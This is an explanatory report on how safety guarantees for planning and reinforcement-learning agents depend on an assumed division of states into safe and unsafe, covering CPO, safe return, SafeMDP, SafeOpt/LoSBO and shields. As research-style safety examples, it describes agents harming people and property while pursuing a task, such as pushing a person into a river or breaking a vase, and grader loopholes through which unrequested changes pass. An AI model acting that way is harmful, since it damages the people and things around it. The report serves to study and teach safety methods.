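# Side-effect guarantees that depend on an assumed division of the environment into safe and unsafe parts

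## What a side-effect guarantee is and what it takes for granted

A side-effect guarantee is a claim, usually backed by a mathematical proof, that an artificial agent will carry out its task without damaging or disturbing the rest of its surroundings. Most such claims come from automated planning, in which a program works out a course of action from a model of the world, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns one from rewards. Many of them depend on someone having already divided the states of the world into safe and unsafe ones, or the things in it into those the agent may change and those it must leave alone. The proof assumes that this division is correct, so if the division is wrong, the agent can cause damage even though the proof is valid.

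In this report, the *modeller* is the person or team who chooses how to describe the world and divides it into safe and unsafe parts. The division is the *partition*, and the *label* of a state or feature is the side it falls on.

### A robot, a room and a switch

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) gives a small example in which a person tells a robot to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The quickest path crosses a carpet, which gets dirty. The robot could instead go through an open door, push one of two boxes aside and open a second door to reach the switch, but the boxes might hold something fragile. Or it could walk all the way round the boxes and only open the door. The person knows what is in the boxes and whether a dirty carpet matters, but nobody has told the robot.

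To prove anything about this robot, somebody has to turn the room into mathematics, and the usual form is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. A *state* is a full description of the room at one moment. It consists of the values of several *features*: where the robot is, whether each door is open, whether the carpet is clean, where each box stands, whether the switch is on. The robot has a set of *actions*, such as moving a step or opening a door. A *transition function*, T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. In the switch room every action has one certain result, for simplicity. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, have an office robot whose attempt to move might succeed 90% of the time and leave it where it was the other 10%. A *reward* r(s, a) scores each action in each state. Add a starting state s₀ and a discount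 factor γ, which can make later rewards count for less, and the MDP is complete:

⟨S, A, T, r, s₀, γ⟩

A *policy* gives the probability of taking each action in each state. The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward from s₀.

None of those six items specifies which changes people mind. Zhang and colleagues assume that their robot has the whole MDP and lacks only that information. The features are also a choice, which Boutilier and colleagues consider an important part of designing the problem. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) point out that a room with a spinning fan may count as constant or as constantly changing, depending on the representation.

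### What counts as a side effect

A side effect is a change to the environment that the task did not call for. It is negative if people object to it. Many side effects are harmless. For example, nobody minds if a robot runs down its battery on the way to a switch.

Amodei and colleagues explain how harmful side effects arise. Suppose a designer rewards a robot only for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The reward gives the robot no reason to go round the vase. The designer can add a penalty for breaking it, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket, damage the walls, or do some other harm the designer did not think of. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, use the term "implicit safety constraints" for things people expect without saying so, such as not scratching the furniture or bumping into anyone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues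 (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, connect the difficulty of specifying all of these with the frame problem, an old puzzle in artificial intelligence about how to specify everything an action leaves unchanged.

Software has the same problem. Program specifications distinguish a *postcondition*, which requires the requested change, from a *frame condition*, which restricts every other change. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) planted errors in correct runs of two benchmarks for software agents to test whether the grading programs would detect them. Every confirmed false pass came from an unrequested change, and the planted omissions and wrong values produced none. Abrich wrote the errors by hand after reading the graders' code, so this difference partly reflects where he looked, and the results don't show how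 often false passes occur in ordinary use.

"Unchanged" also needs a point of comparison. Zhang and colleagues compare each feature with its value at the start, which works when only the agent changes the environment. Amodei and colleagues warn that when other things change it too, an agent that avoids any departure from the starting state will also resist changes caused by nature or other people. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare with the result of a *baseline policy*, a default course of action such as doing nothing, so that the agent is not held responsible for what would have happened anyway.

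A guarantee about harm can concern what the agent does while learning or what objective it pursues, and the two are easily confused. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a cleaning robot experimenting with ways of mopping might put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Its objective may be fine, but its experimenting causes damage, which they call the problem of *safe exploration*. The robot that knocks over the vase to save time may have nothing left to learn. Its objective is wrong and would stay wrong even with perfect learning and unlimited data. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses exploration. It proves that its algorithm satisfies its safety constraints throughout learning, with high probability and under certain regularity conditions. This guarantee covers the vase only if someone included it in the constraints.

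Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to remove an agent's incentive to control part of its environment, which they distinguish from keeping that part unchanged. In one of their simulations, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person blocks the short path. An ordinary reward-maximising agent pushes the person into the river. Their training objective removes the gain from doing so, and the agent takes the long way round. But if the agent takes a random action one time in ten, it sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then uses the short path, which is now open.

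### Three forms of partition

The most direct partition sorts whole states into *safe* and *unsafe*. A state with the wet mop in the outlet is unsafe, so the agent must never enter it, or only rarely enough to stay under some limit. Work on safe learning often uses this partition. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the benefit of these functions as confidence that the agent will not enter unsafe states during learning or deployment.

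Zhang and colleagues sort features instead. The robot may change *free* features, such as its own location and the switch, but must not change *locked* ones. It has no instruction about *unknown* features and treats them as locked until the person says otherwise (most of the paper concerns which questions the robot should ask). This also partitions the states, because a state is off limits if any locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value.

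Marking features as free or not, rather than judging each state, saves a lot of work. For example, a robot might move on a floor of 36 squares, with three doors that are open or closed, three boxes that have moved or not, a carpet that is clean or dirty, and a switch that is on or off. That makes 36 × 2⁸ = 9,216 states. If only the robot's location and the switch are free, 72 of those states are permitted and 9,144 are not, and nobody has to inspect them one by one. But a mistake about one feature misclassifies many states at once, since wrongly marking even a single box as free permits another 72.

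Farquhar and colleagues divide the state into a *robust* part and a *delicate* part. A part is delicate if it is both subtle (it is hard to specify a reward for it) and manipulable (deliberate action on it can easily do harm). Their example is a person's political beliefs, which a content recommender might shift to make the person more predictable. This form of partition does not forbid any state. The agent is allowed to affect the delicate part, and will, but the training removes any incentive to use that part as a means to the goal.

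So the safety of the result also requires the delicate state to be *stable*, meaning that an agent with no incentive to control it is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a manipulable but stable system to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but not under random handling. One counterexample is enough to show that a system is unstable, but they describe proving stability as an open challenge and a matter of degree. They also say that it is unclear how to divide a real setting into the variables their method needs, and that deciding which parts are delicate is a complicated ethical choice.

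### From the model to the real room

In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) define terms for describing the gap between proving that a room will be undamaged and the room actually being undamaged. They study cyber-physical systems, which are machines in which software controls physical parts, and start from four items: the model m; the material x used in the design, such as training data and calibration logs; the real system w; and the conditions e in which it operates.

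An *abstract guarantee*, written Ĝ, is a property of m and x alone. "No policy from this planner changes a locked feature in this MDP" is one, and a mathematician can establish it without ever seeing the robot. An *operational guarantee*, G, is a statement about w and e that observation could prove false: this robot, in this house, will not damage what its owner wants kept. An *assumption*, A, is a condition on the whole configuration u = (w, e, m, x), and it must be possible both for it to hold and for it to fail. Li and colleagues join the three like this:

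(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies". The formula means that if the model and its design material satisfy the abstract guarantee, and the assumptions hold, then the real system in its real environment satisfies the operational guarantee. One of their examples of an assumption is "no distribution shift", which means that what the system observes in use follows the same statistical pattern as the data from its design. Engineers can test this assumption, and if it fails the test, they should stop trusting a guarantee that depends on it.

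The arrow runs one way. If an assumption fails, it does not follow that the robot breaks something; the owner may be lucky. It follows only that the proof no longer gives a reason to expect safety. (Li and colleagues call an assumption a necessary condition for a guarantee, which is a little stronger than their formula, where the assumptions are part of a sufficient one.)

Requiring that an assumption could fail rules out statements too vague to test. Li and colleagues excluded statements such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably" from their survey because nothing would count as a violation. "The modeller labelled the room sensibly" has the same defect. But someone could check "nothing in the two boxes breaks if the robot pushes them half a metre" by opening the boxes.

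Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that the robot has the complete MDP and that its information about the features agrees with the person's view, so that the person also counts as free whatever the robot counts as free. A follow-up on the same room, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), adds the assumption that the robot is given a list of features that the person understands. The robot can do damage if any of these three assumptions fails.

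### How the partition can be wrong

Suppose one of the boxes holds glassware, but the modeller or owner marks it as free. The robot pushes it aside and the glass breaks. The state description included the box, and the model correctly predicted that it would move, so only the label was wrong. An unsafe state labelled "safe" is a *missed state*. The opposite mistake reduces performance. If the modeller needlessly locks both the carpet and the second door, the robot has no permitted route to the switch and can only stand still and report that it cannot do the job.

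*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because its model does not register the dirt as a side effect. If the state description has no entry for the rug, a room with a clean rug and a room with a dirty one are the same state, so any label applies to both. Careful labelling cannot fix this, and the modeller has to add the missing feature.

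One of Abrich's test cases has this structure. In a task from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, an agent must send payment requests to the coworkers who have not paid for a dinner. The correct run sends three. The benchmark's tests check each request's amount against the amount expected for its receiver, but they don't count the requests, so a run with a fourth, duplicate request also passes. Abrich added a count to the tests for this task and for a similar one about a song queue. The amended tests rejected all six runs with duplicates and passed all six correct runs.

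**Wrong dynamics.** The transition function can be wrong even when the features and labels are right. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that has to open the door of a house to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. Their model includes the wind. If the model left out the wind but kept everything else, the vase would still be a feature and the modeller could still lock it, but an open door would have no effect on the vase. The planner could then prove that its policy leaves the vase intact, even though the vase would break in the real house.

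Methods differ in how much they rely on known dynamics. The 2025 review finds that most model-based methods give strict guarantees, while model-free methods, which learn without an explicit model, give probabilistic bounds. It attributes the difference to prior information about the system's dynamics. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) states that model checking, the automatic verification of a system's model, is hard to apply when the transition function is unavailable or the environment is too complex to approximate.

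Model-free methods still rely on the assumption, however. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) presents one such method and states that safety during training depends on the knowledge acquired about the environment. The method's bound on expected cost depends on the accuracy of a learned cost estimate, so an error about the dynamics can reappear as an error in that estimate.

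Real incidents do not always fit neatly into these categories. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2021), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, mention a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, spreading the mess around the house. This could be a missing feature, since the cleaner apparently had no entry for faeces, or wrong dynamics, if its model implied that driving over dirt removes it. Another cleaner, in South Korea, mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and caught it. That looks more like a wrong label, though the error was in the machine's perception and perhaps not in anything a person wrote down. According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, the problem emerged only after the cleaner was deployed in Asia, presumably because earlier tests had included few people lying on the floor.

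## Reading guarantees from learning methods: cost limits and safe exploration

Someone who decides that a carpet or a vase is off limits still has to build that restriction into a program that learns by trial and error. One way is to give the program a second score, called a *cost*, that rises whenever it enters an unsafe state, and to limit the average cost. Another is to give it a few states known to be safe and let it cautiously add more by taking measurements. Researchers have proved theorems about both methods, but "safe" means quite different things in them, so a reader has to check what each theorem limits and for how long.

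### A limit on expected cost

A *constrained Markov decision process* is an MDP, like the one for the switch room, with a cost function and a limit added. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, take the framework from Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. The cost function C(s, a, s′) attaches a number to each transition, much as a reward function does. A policy π then has an expected discounted cost:

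Jc(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

The agent must find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost, Jc(π), is at most the limit d. The modeller can add more cost functions, each with its own limit. If the model is small and fully known, linear programming finds the best policy. The abstract guarantee is that this policy's expected cost in the model does not exceed d.

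The cost function contains the safe and unsafe labels. In their experiments, Achiam and colleagues divided the states into safe and unsafe and assigned a cost of 1 to each step in an unsafe state. Jc is then the expected discounted number of unsafe steps, or the policy's *occupancy* of the unsafe states. In one task, a simulated robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but has to stay inside a narrower safe region. The region has no walls, and only the cost function defines its boundary.

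The word "expected" in this guarantee is easy to overlook. Safety Gymnasium is a suite of simulated robot tasks that, according to *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is built around limits on expected total cost, with a standard limit of 25. Suppose a robot's cost is 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 250 in the tenth. Its average cost is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 250 = 25

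so it meets the limit. An episode in many of these tasks lasts 1,000 steps. If each unsafe step costs 1, this robot spends a quarter of every tenth episode in a hazard. A robot that makes 25 unsafe steps in every episode also meets the limit. So does one that has 39 clean episodes and spends the whole of the fortieth in the hazard. These are very different robots to have in a house.

A limit on the average cost restricts bad episodes slightly. Costs can't be negative, so by Markov's inequality the chance that an episode costs k or more is at most d/k. For k = 250 that is 10%, so the example above is as bad as the limit allows. For k = 1 the bound is 25, which doesn't restrict a probability. To guarantee that the chance of even one unsafe step is below 1%, a modeller would have to set the limit below 0.01. A limit of 0 gives the outright ban that a locked feature needs.

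One response is to limit the spread of the costs as well as their average. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) adds a constraint named after Cantelli's inequality, which uses the variance to bound the chance of a large value. The robot that always incurs a cost of 25 has a standard deviation of 0, while the robot that incurs a cost of 250 one time in ten has a standard deviation of 75. A constraint that uses the variance can therefore allow the first robot and exclude the second.

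The discount factor also changes what a limit means. With γ = 0.99, an unsafe step at time 500 adds only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, to the discounted cost. A robot that was always in the hazard would have a discounted cost of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A discounted limit of 25 would therefore let the robot spend a quarter of its discounted time in the hazard, whereas an undiscounted limit of 25 over 1,000 steps allows 2.5%. *Stochastic Decision Horizons* uses the same conversion, d(1 − γ), to turn Safety Gymnasium's limit d into a limit per step. A reported "cost limit 25" is ambiguous unless it is clear which total the limit applies to.

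### Constrained Policy Optimization, step by step

Linear programming doesn't work for a robot with a continuous range of positions and speeds. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) improves a neural network policy through many small updates. Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy produced during training to stay within the limit.

The difficulty is that the program has to judge a new policy's cost before running it. It has data only from the current policy, πₖ. CPO therefore uses the *cost advantage* Ac(s, a), which is the extra expected cost of taking action a once in state s and then going back to πₖ, compared with following πₖ all along. It accepts a new policy π only if

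Jc(πₖ) + E[Ac(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

where the states come from the current policy's visits and the actions from the new policy. This is an approximation, because a policy that acts differently will also end up in different states. To keep the approximation reasonable, CPO allows the new policy to differ from the old one only by a small amount δ, measured as an average divergence between their choices of action. The policies within this distance form the *trust region*.

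One round of the algorithm goes like this:

1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Estimate from the recordings which changes to the network would raise the reward, which would raise the cost, and how far the current cost is from the limit.
3. Calculate the change that gains the most reward while staying within the limit and the trust region, treating reward and cost as straight lines near the current policy.
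4. If no change within the trust region meets the limit, ignore the reward and take a step that only lowers the cost.
5. Shorten the step until the estimated constraints hold, and adopt the new policy.

Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's true expected cost satisfies

Jc(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy's actions have in any state. The second term is the permitted excess over the limit. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the expected cost may exceed the limit by up to 0.99 × √0.02 / (1 − 0.99)² ≈ 1,400 times ε. With the same δ, the multiplier is about 13 for γ = 0.9 and about 141,000 for γ = 0.999.

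With costs of 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100. If the limit is 25, the bound rules something out only when the allowed excess, 1,400ε, is below 75, so ε has to be below about 0.054. This means that in every state, the new policy's choice of action can change the expected cost by at most about a twentieth of one unsafe step. To keep the excess below one unsafe step, ε has to be below 0.0007.

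In CPO, ε shrinks as the new policy gets closer to the old one, and it is zero if they are the same. But the trust region limits the average change, while ε depends on the worst state, and a policy can change a great deal in a state it rarely visits. Nobody can measure ε directly for a large problem either. The simulated humanoid in the CPO experiments, for example, has a state of 102 numbers, and nobody can check every combination.

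The bound also applies only to an exact solution of the update, whereas the program solves an approximation based on a finite sample of recordings. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, which extends the CPO analysis, states that its own bounds, like CPO's, leave out the error from estimating advantages and costs from samples. It also states that the bound loosens as the discount factor approaches 1 unless the trust region shrinks to match. At γ = 0.99, reducing the multiplier from 1,400 to 1 would require a δ of about five billionths.

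Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that provably meets the original limit. It replaces the trust region with a penalty for changing the policy, but they dropped it because its steps would be too small in practice. To interpret the claim that "CPO guarantees constraint satisfaction", a reader therefore needs to know whether it refers to the penalty update, the trust-region update with its permitted excess, or the program that approximates the trust-region update.

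Because of these errors, Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin. On top of the cost for unsafe states, they added a cost for the predicted probability of entering one within a fixed number of steps, using a model learned during training. They then trained a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid to run in a circle, and the first two also to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the average cost close to the limit in every task. A competing method, which learns the size of a penalty alongside the policy, usually ended up within the limit but exceeded it during training. Fixed penalties worked badly. For the ant running in a circle, a penalty weight of 1 led to huge costs, and with a weight of 5 the policy never learned to earn any reward. These results are much more encouraging than the bound, but they are averages over five or ten training runs, and most of the plotted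 costs include the safety margin.

### Violations in benchmarks

OpenAI released *Safety Gym* (2019) to measure progress on agents that respect safety constraints while they train. In *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration and ran several constrained algorithms on the new tasks as a baseline for later work. More recent papers mostly report results on Safety Gymnasium or newer suites instead.

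The labels in these suites cover only a few kinds of behavior. In the Safety Gymnasium tasks that *SB-TRPO* (2025) used, the agent incurs a cost for touching hazards, displacing them, leaving safe regions or exceeding a speed limit. Meeting the cost limit shows only that the agent avoids these things on average.

Even by this measure, recent algorithms do not reliably stay within the limit. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained agents to reach goals and press buttons in Safety Gymnasium with a cost limit of 25. Two established algorithms, PCPO and IPO, earned more reward than the paper's own method but did not find a policy that met the limit. The paper's method was safer, but its policies still frequently exceeded the limit with the setting used in those tests.

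Those figures describe policies at or near the end of training, so they leave out violations earlier in training. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, also totals how far each method exceeds the limit over the whole of training. One algorithm, P3O, learned faster than two penalty-based algorithms on five of eight tasks, but had the highest cumulative violation on seven of the eight. On a task in which a humanoid has to keep to a speed limit, its average overshoot was larger than the cost limit itself. Violations during training hardly matter in simulation, where there is no real hazard, but they are real damage if a robot learns in someone's house.

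### Being able to return

A cost limit allows some visits to unsafe states, but a single visit may end the experiment for a helicopter that is learning to fly. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) points out that most exploration algorithms assume an *ergodic* environment, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. This assumption fails for a helicopter that crashes and can't take off again, or a skier who goes down into a valley without a lift and can't get back up.

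Safety here means the ability to return. A policy is safe at level 0.98 if an agent recalled at a random time could get back to its home state with probability at least 0.98 by following some return policy. This probability is calculated under a *belief*, a probability distribution over possible transition functions that represents the modeller's uncertainty about the environment, so the 0.98 figure is wrong if the belief is badly wrong.

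Moldovan and Abbeel conclude that safety is a property of policies, which is an argument against labelling states at all. In their small example, one policy starts with action a and then keeps switching between actions a and b, and it is safe at level 0.8. Another policy starts in the same state with the same action and reaches the same next state, but then repeats action c until it falls, with certainty, into a state with no exit. The shared state and first action are neither safe nor unsafe, because safety depends on what the agent does next and how often. A modeller could avoid this problem by adding the number of visits to the state description, but would have to know that the count matters.

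Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method is fast in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. They plan with the average of the possible transition functions and subtract a penalty wherever the transitions are uncertain. Every policy that meets this condition is safe at the chosen level, but some safe policies don't meet it.

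They tested this on a simulated Mars rover exploring an area of 2 km by 1 km, using real terrain data, for 15,000 steps. They measured progress as the reduction in uncertainty about the map:

| Required safety level | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| None | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Caution made exploration more efficient in this case, but only up to a point, since relaxing the required safety level from 0.98 to 0.70 increased exploration nearly fivefold.

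This guarantee covers only a short period. The algorithm makes a new plan after every step and treats the agent's current position as the new home state, so each plan protects the way back only to where that plan began. The algorithm does not add up the risk over the whole journey. If an agent used its full 2% allowance 35 times, and the risks were independent, its chance of getting through them all would be about 49%.

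### SafeMDP: extending a known safe set

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) deals with an agent that does not know which states are safe. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, keeps the idea of a return path and adds a way to infer which states are safe. The modeller chooses a measurable quantity r(s), the *safety feature*, and a threshold h, and a state is safe if r(s) ≥ h. The agent does not know r in advance but can take noisy measurements of it in the states it visits. It knows the transition function, which is deterministic.

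Nothing could be safe here without further assumptions, because the first step into an unmeasured state might be fatal. Turchetta and colleagues assume that the agent starts in a set of states S₀ that someone already knows to be safe, with safe paths between them. They also assume that r changes gradually, and they need this in two forms. The first is a *Lipschitz constant* L, which limits how fast r can change with distance: between two states a distance D apart, r differs by at most L × D. The second is a limit on the *RKHS norm* of r. This is a single number that measures how rough a function is relative to a *kernel*, the modeller's formula for how closely the values at two states go together. (RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the set of functions that the kernel can describe.)

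With these assumptions the algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. Use the measurements so far to calculate an interval for r in every state. The model for this is a *Gaussian process*, which gives a predicted value and a standard deviation σ. The interval extends √βₜ standard deviations on each side of the prediction.
2. Label a state safe if a state already in the safe set is close enough to vouch for it. If the lower end of the interval at state s′ is l, then every state at a distance D with l − L × D ≥ h is safe.
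3. Of these, keep only the states that the agent can reach from the current safe set and from which it can get back without leaving safe states.
4. Among the remaining states, find those where a good measurement could make further states safe, and pick the one with the widest interval.
5. Go there by the shortest safe path, take a measurement and start again. Stop when the intervals are narrow enough.

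For example, suppose the threshold is 0 and the agent assumes that r changes by at most 2 per metre. If it is confident that r is at least 3 where it stands, it can label everything within 1.5 metres safe without having been there. But if r can really change by 4 per metre, only the ground within 0.75 metres is guaranteed to be safe, and the agent may have mislabelled ground between 0.75 and 1.5 metres away. Any states there that are below the threshold are missed states, caused by the smoothness assumption even though no person labelled a state.

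The theorem is stronger than the previous guarantees. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never visits a state below the threshold at any point in the exploration. With the same probability it also explores the whole safely reachable region, up to a chosen accuracy, after a finite number of measurements. (The letter δ is a trap for readers. In CPO it is the size of an update. Moldovan and Abbeel use it for the safety level, so that 0.98 is cautious, and in SafeMDP it is the chance of failure, so that 0.98 would be reckless.)

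The theorem requires intervals of a particular width, with

βₜ = 2B + 300 · Iₜ · ln³(t/δ)

where B limits the square of the RKHS norm and Iₜ is the most information that t measurements could give about r. After 100 measurements with δ = 0.01, the logarithm is about 9.2 and its cube about 780. Even if Iₜ were only 1, βₜ would be above 234,000, and the interval would extend about 480 standard deviations on each side. An agent with intervals that wide would probably never leave its starting set.

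Turchetta and colleagues did not use this value in their experiment. They simulated a rover on 120 by 70 metres of Martian terrain, with a hill it could not climb and a crater it could not leave. They set βₜ to 2 throughout, which is about 1.4 standard deviations under their definition of the interval. They say this choice aims for safety in each iteration, not across all iterations together. They also tuned the Gaussian process for both safety and good exploration, and classified states directly from its intervals, without the Lipschitz constant. In 525 iterations, the rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move. A version that ignored return paths soon got stuck, and a version that ignored the safety threshold entered the crater and attempted an unsafe move. The experiment is good evidence that the design works on this terrain, but the theorem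 does not cover the run.

The two Mars experiments also show how much the modeller decides what counts as safe. Both simulate the Mars Science Laboratory rover at the same latitude and longitude and cite the same engineering guide. Moldovan and Abbeel allow the rover to climb slopes of up to 5 degrees, the steepest it could climb without slipping. Turchetta and colleagues give 30 degrees as the maximum and use 25 to be careful, so only their model permits a 20-degree climb. The difference in scale may explain part of this, since one model uses 20-metre squares and the other 1-metre squares.

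Smoothness is a more natural assumption for terrain than for many household side effects. The height of the ground usually changes gradually, but a vase is either intact or broken. Turchetta and colleagues note that safe exploration is impossible without prior knowledge in some cases, such as when the safety feature is discontinuous. The modeller could use a smoother safety feature, such as the robot's distance from the vase, but the guarantee would then be about that distance, and someone would have to know what distance is safe.

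### What happens when someone guesses the smoothness

SafeMDP extends SafeOpt, an earlier algorithm for *Bayesian optimisation*, which searches for the best setting of something by testing a few settings one at a time. An engineer might use SafeOpt to tune a robot's controller without testing a setting that makes the robot crash. SafeOpt depends on the same kind of intervals, and *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when those intervals are wrong.

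They found that every implementation they knew of replaced the theoretical width with a convenient constant, usually 2, 3 or 4 standard deviations, which removes the theoretical guarantee. To test whether a constant width might still be safe in practice, they generated 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10 and drew 10,000 sets of noisy measurements from each. With a width of 2 standard deviations, the true function left the interval somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 sets on average. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, larger than the average itself. The constant worked well for some functions and failed often for others, and a user who doesn't know the function can't tell which case applies.

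They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one function, with a permitted failure rate of 1%, or 100 runs, wherever they calculated the width from the theory:

| How they set the width of the interval | Runs that tested an unsafe setting |
|---|---|
| Constant of 2 standard deviations | 2,862 |
| Valid formula, with the true norm of 10 | 0 |
| Valid formula, with a wrong norm of 2.5 | 1,338 |

The last row matters most for reading guarantees, because the algorithm and the formula were correct and only the assumed norm was wrong. The formula adds the norm to its other terms, so assuming 2.5 instead of 10 made every interval 7.5 standard deviations narrower on each side. The failure rate was over 13 times the limit in the proof. This rate comes from one artificial function and one threshold, so it doesn't tell us how often a real robot would fail, but it shows that the guarantee depends on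 the assumed norm.

Assuming a norm that is much too large also fails, because the intervals become so wide that the algorithm cannot label anything new as safe and gets stuck. Fiedler and colleagues add that nobody has a good sense of what a cautious value would be. They went through the known mathematical descriptions of the RKHS norm and found no way to get a numerical limit from what an engineer typically knows about a machine. This is a serious objection because SafeOpt is meant for situations where nobody may tune it by trial and error first.

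Their first remedy, Real-β-SafeOpt, calculates the width from a valid and less wasteful formula. This is the version that had no failures with the true norm. It still needs the norm. Their second, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization or LoSBO, removes the norm from the safety rule altogether. If a test of setting x gives the value y, the noise is never more than E and the function never changes faster than L, then a setting at a distance D from x is safe whenever

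y − E − L × D ≥ h

The Gaussian process now only helps choose which safe setting to test next, so a bad model slows the search but doesn't make it unsafe. The guarantee is deterministic. If the starting set is safe and L and E are valid, the algorithm never tests an unsafe setting. In exchange, LoSBO loses SafeOpt's proof that the search will explore everything it safely can.

LoSBO's assumptions can still be false, but Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers can understand and check them. A limit L on how fast performance changes as a setting changes has a plain meaning, unlike a limit on the RKHS norm. They also warn against estimating L by testing, because the tests would already have to be safe.

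Other researchers kept the norm and tried to estimate it from data. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates it during the search, so it does not need the norm in advance. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe, whereas earlier work had statistical guarantees only for the estimate. These methods make progress on the objection, but both still assume that the kernel can describe the function. The data also come from settings already tested, so the estimates presumably rely on some assumption about the function at untested settings.

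In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) maintain that a bound on the norm still cannot be derived from ordinary engineering knowledge, and that SafeOpt-type algorithms cannot be guaranteed safe in practice while they depend on one. They recommend LoSBO, with a Lipschitz constant taken from the physics of the machine or from a detailed simulation, and leave practitioners to judge in each case whether its assumptions hold.

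The table sets out what the theorems promise, which in several cases is more than the corresponding programs have delivered.

| Method | What it promises | Over what period | Who supplies the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution of a constrained MDP | Expected cost within the limit, in the model | One run of the finished policy, with later steps discounted | The modeller, in the cost function |
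| CPO | Expected cost within the limit plus the permitted excess | Each policy produced by an exact update during training | The modeller, in the cost function |
| Safe return, from Moldovan and Abbeel | A chosen probability of getting home, given the modeller's belief | From each new plan until a random recall | The modeller, by stating which moves are possible and how likely; no list of unsafe states |
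| SafeMDP | With probability at least 1 − δ, no visit to a state below the threshold | The whole exploration | The modeller chooses the safety feature, threshold and starting set; the algorithm infers the rest |
| LoSBO | No test of a setting below the threshold, if L and E are valid | The whole search | The same division as in SafeMDP |

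## Reading the guarantee of a shield

A *shield* is a component that checks a learning program's actions and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. It is separate from the program, unlike cost limits and growing safe sets, which are part of it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield that guarantees the agent never breaks the safety rules, either during or after learning, whichever learning algorithm it uses. The guarantee depends on a model of the environment that someone has to write first.

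### From a safety rule to a game

The modeller supplies three things. One is a *safety specification*, which the method turns into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that changes state according to what happens at each step. Some of its states are safe and the rest are not. Because the automaton has a memory, it can forbid sequences of events as well as single ones. In one experiment, a robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row, so the automaton has to count the steps.

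The modeller also supplies an *observer function*, which turns each real state into an observation for the shield. (Alshiekh and colleagues call the observation a label, but it doesn't indicate whether the state is safe.) The shield can't distinguish states that give the same observation. In a driving experiment, the real state is the car's position and heading, but the shield receives only the side on which the car is within 60 pixels of a wall, so a pedestrian in the road would not change its input.

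The last item is an *abstraction*, a simplified model of the environment that specifies which observations can follow which actions, without giving probabilities. It must include everything that can happen in the real environment, and it may also include things that never happen there.

A computer combines the specification and the abstraction into a *safety game* between two players, the environment and the system. In each turn, the environment picks any observation that the abstraction allows, and then the system picks an action. The system loses if the specification automaton reaches an unsafe state. Treating the environment as an opponent covers the worst case, although the real environment isn't one.

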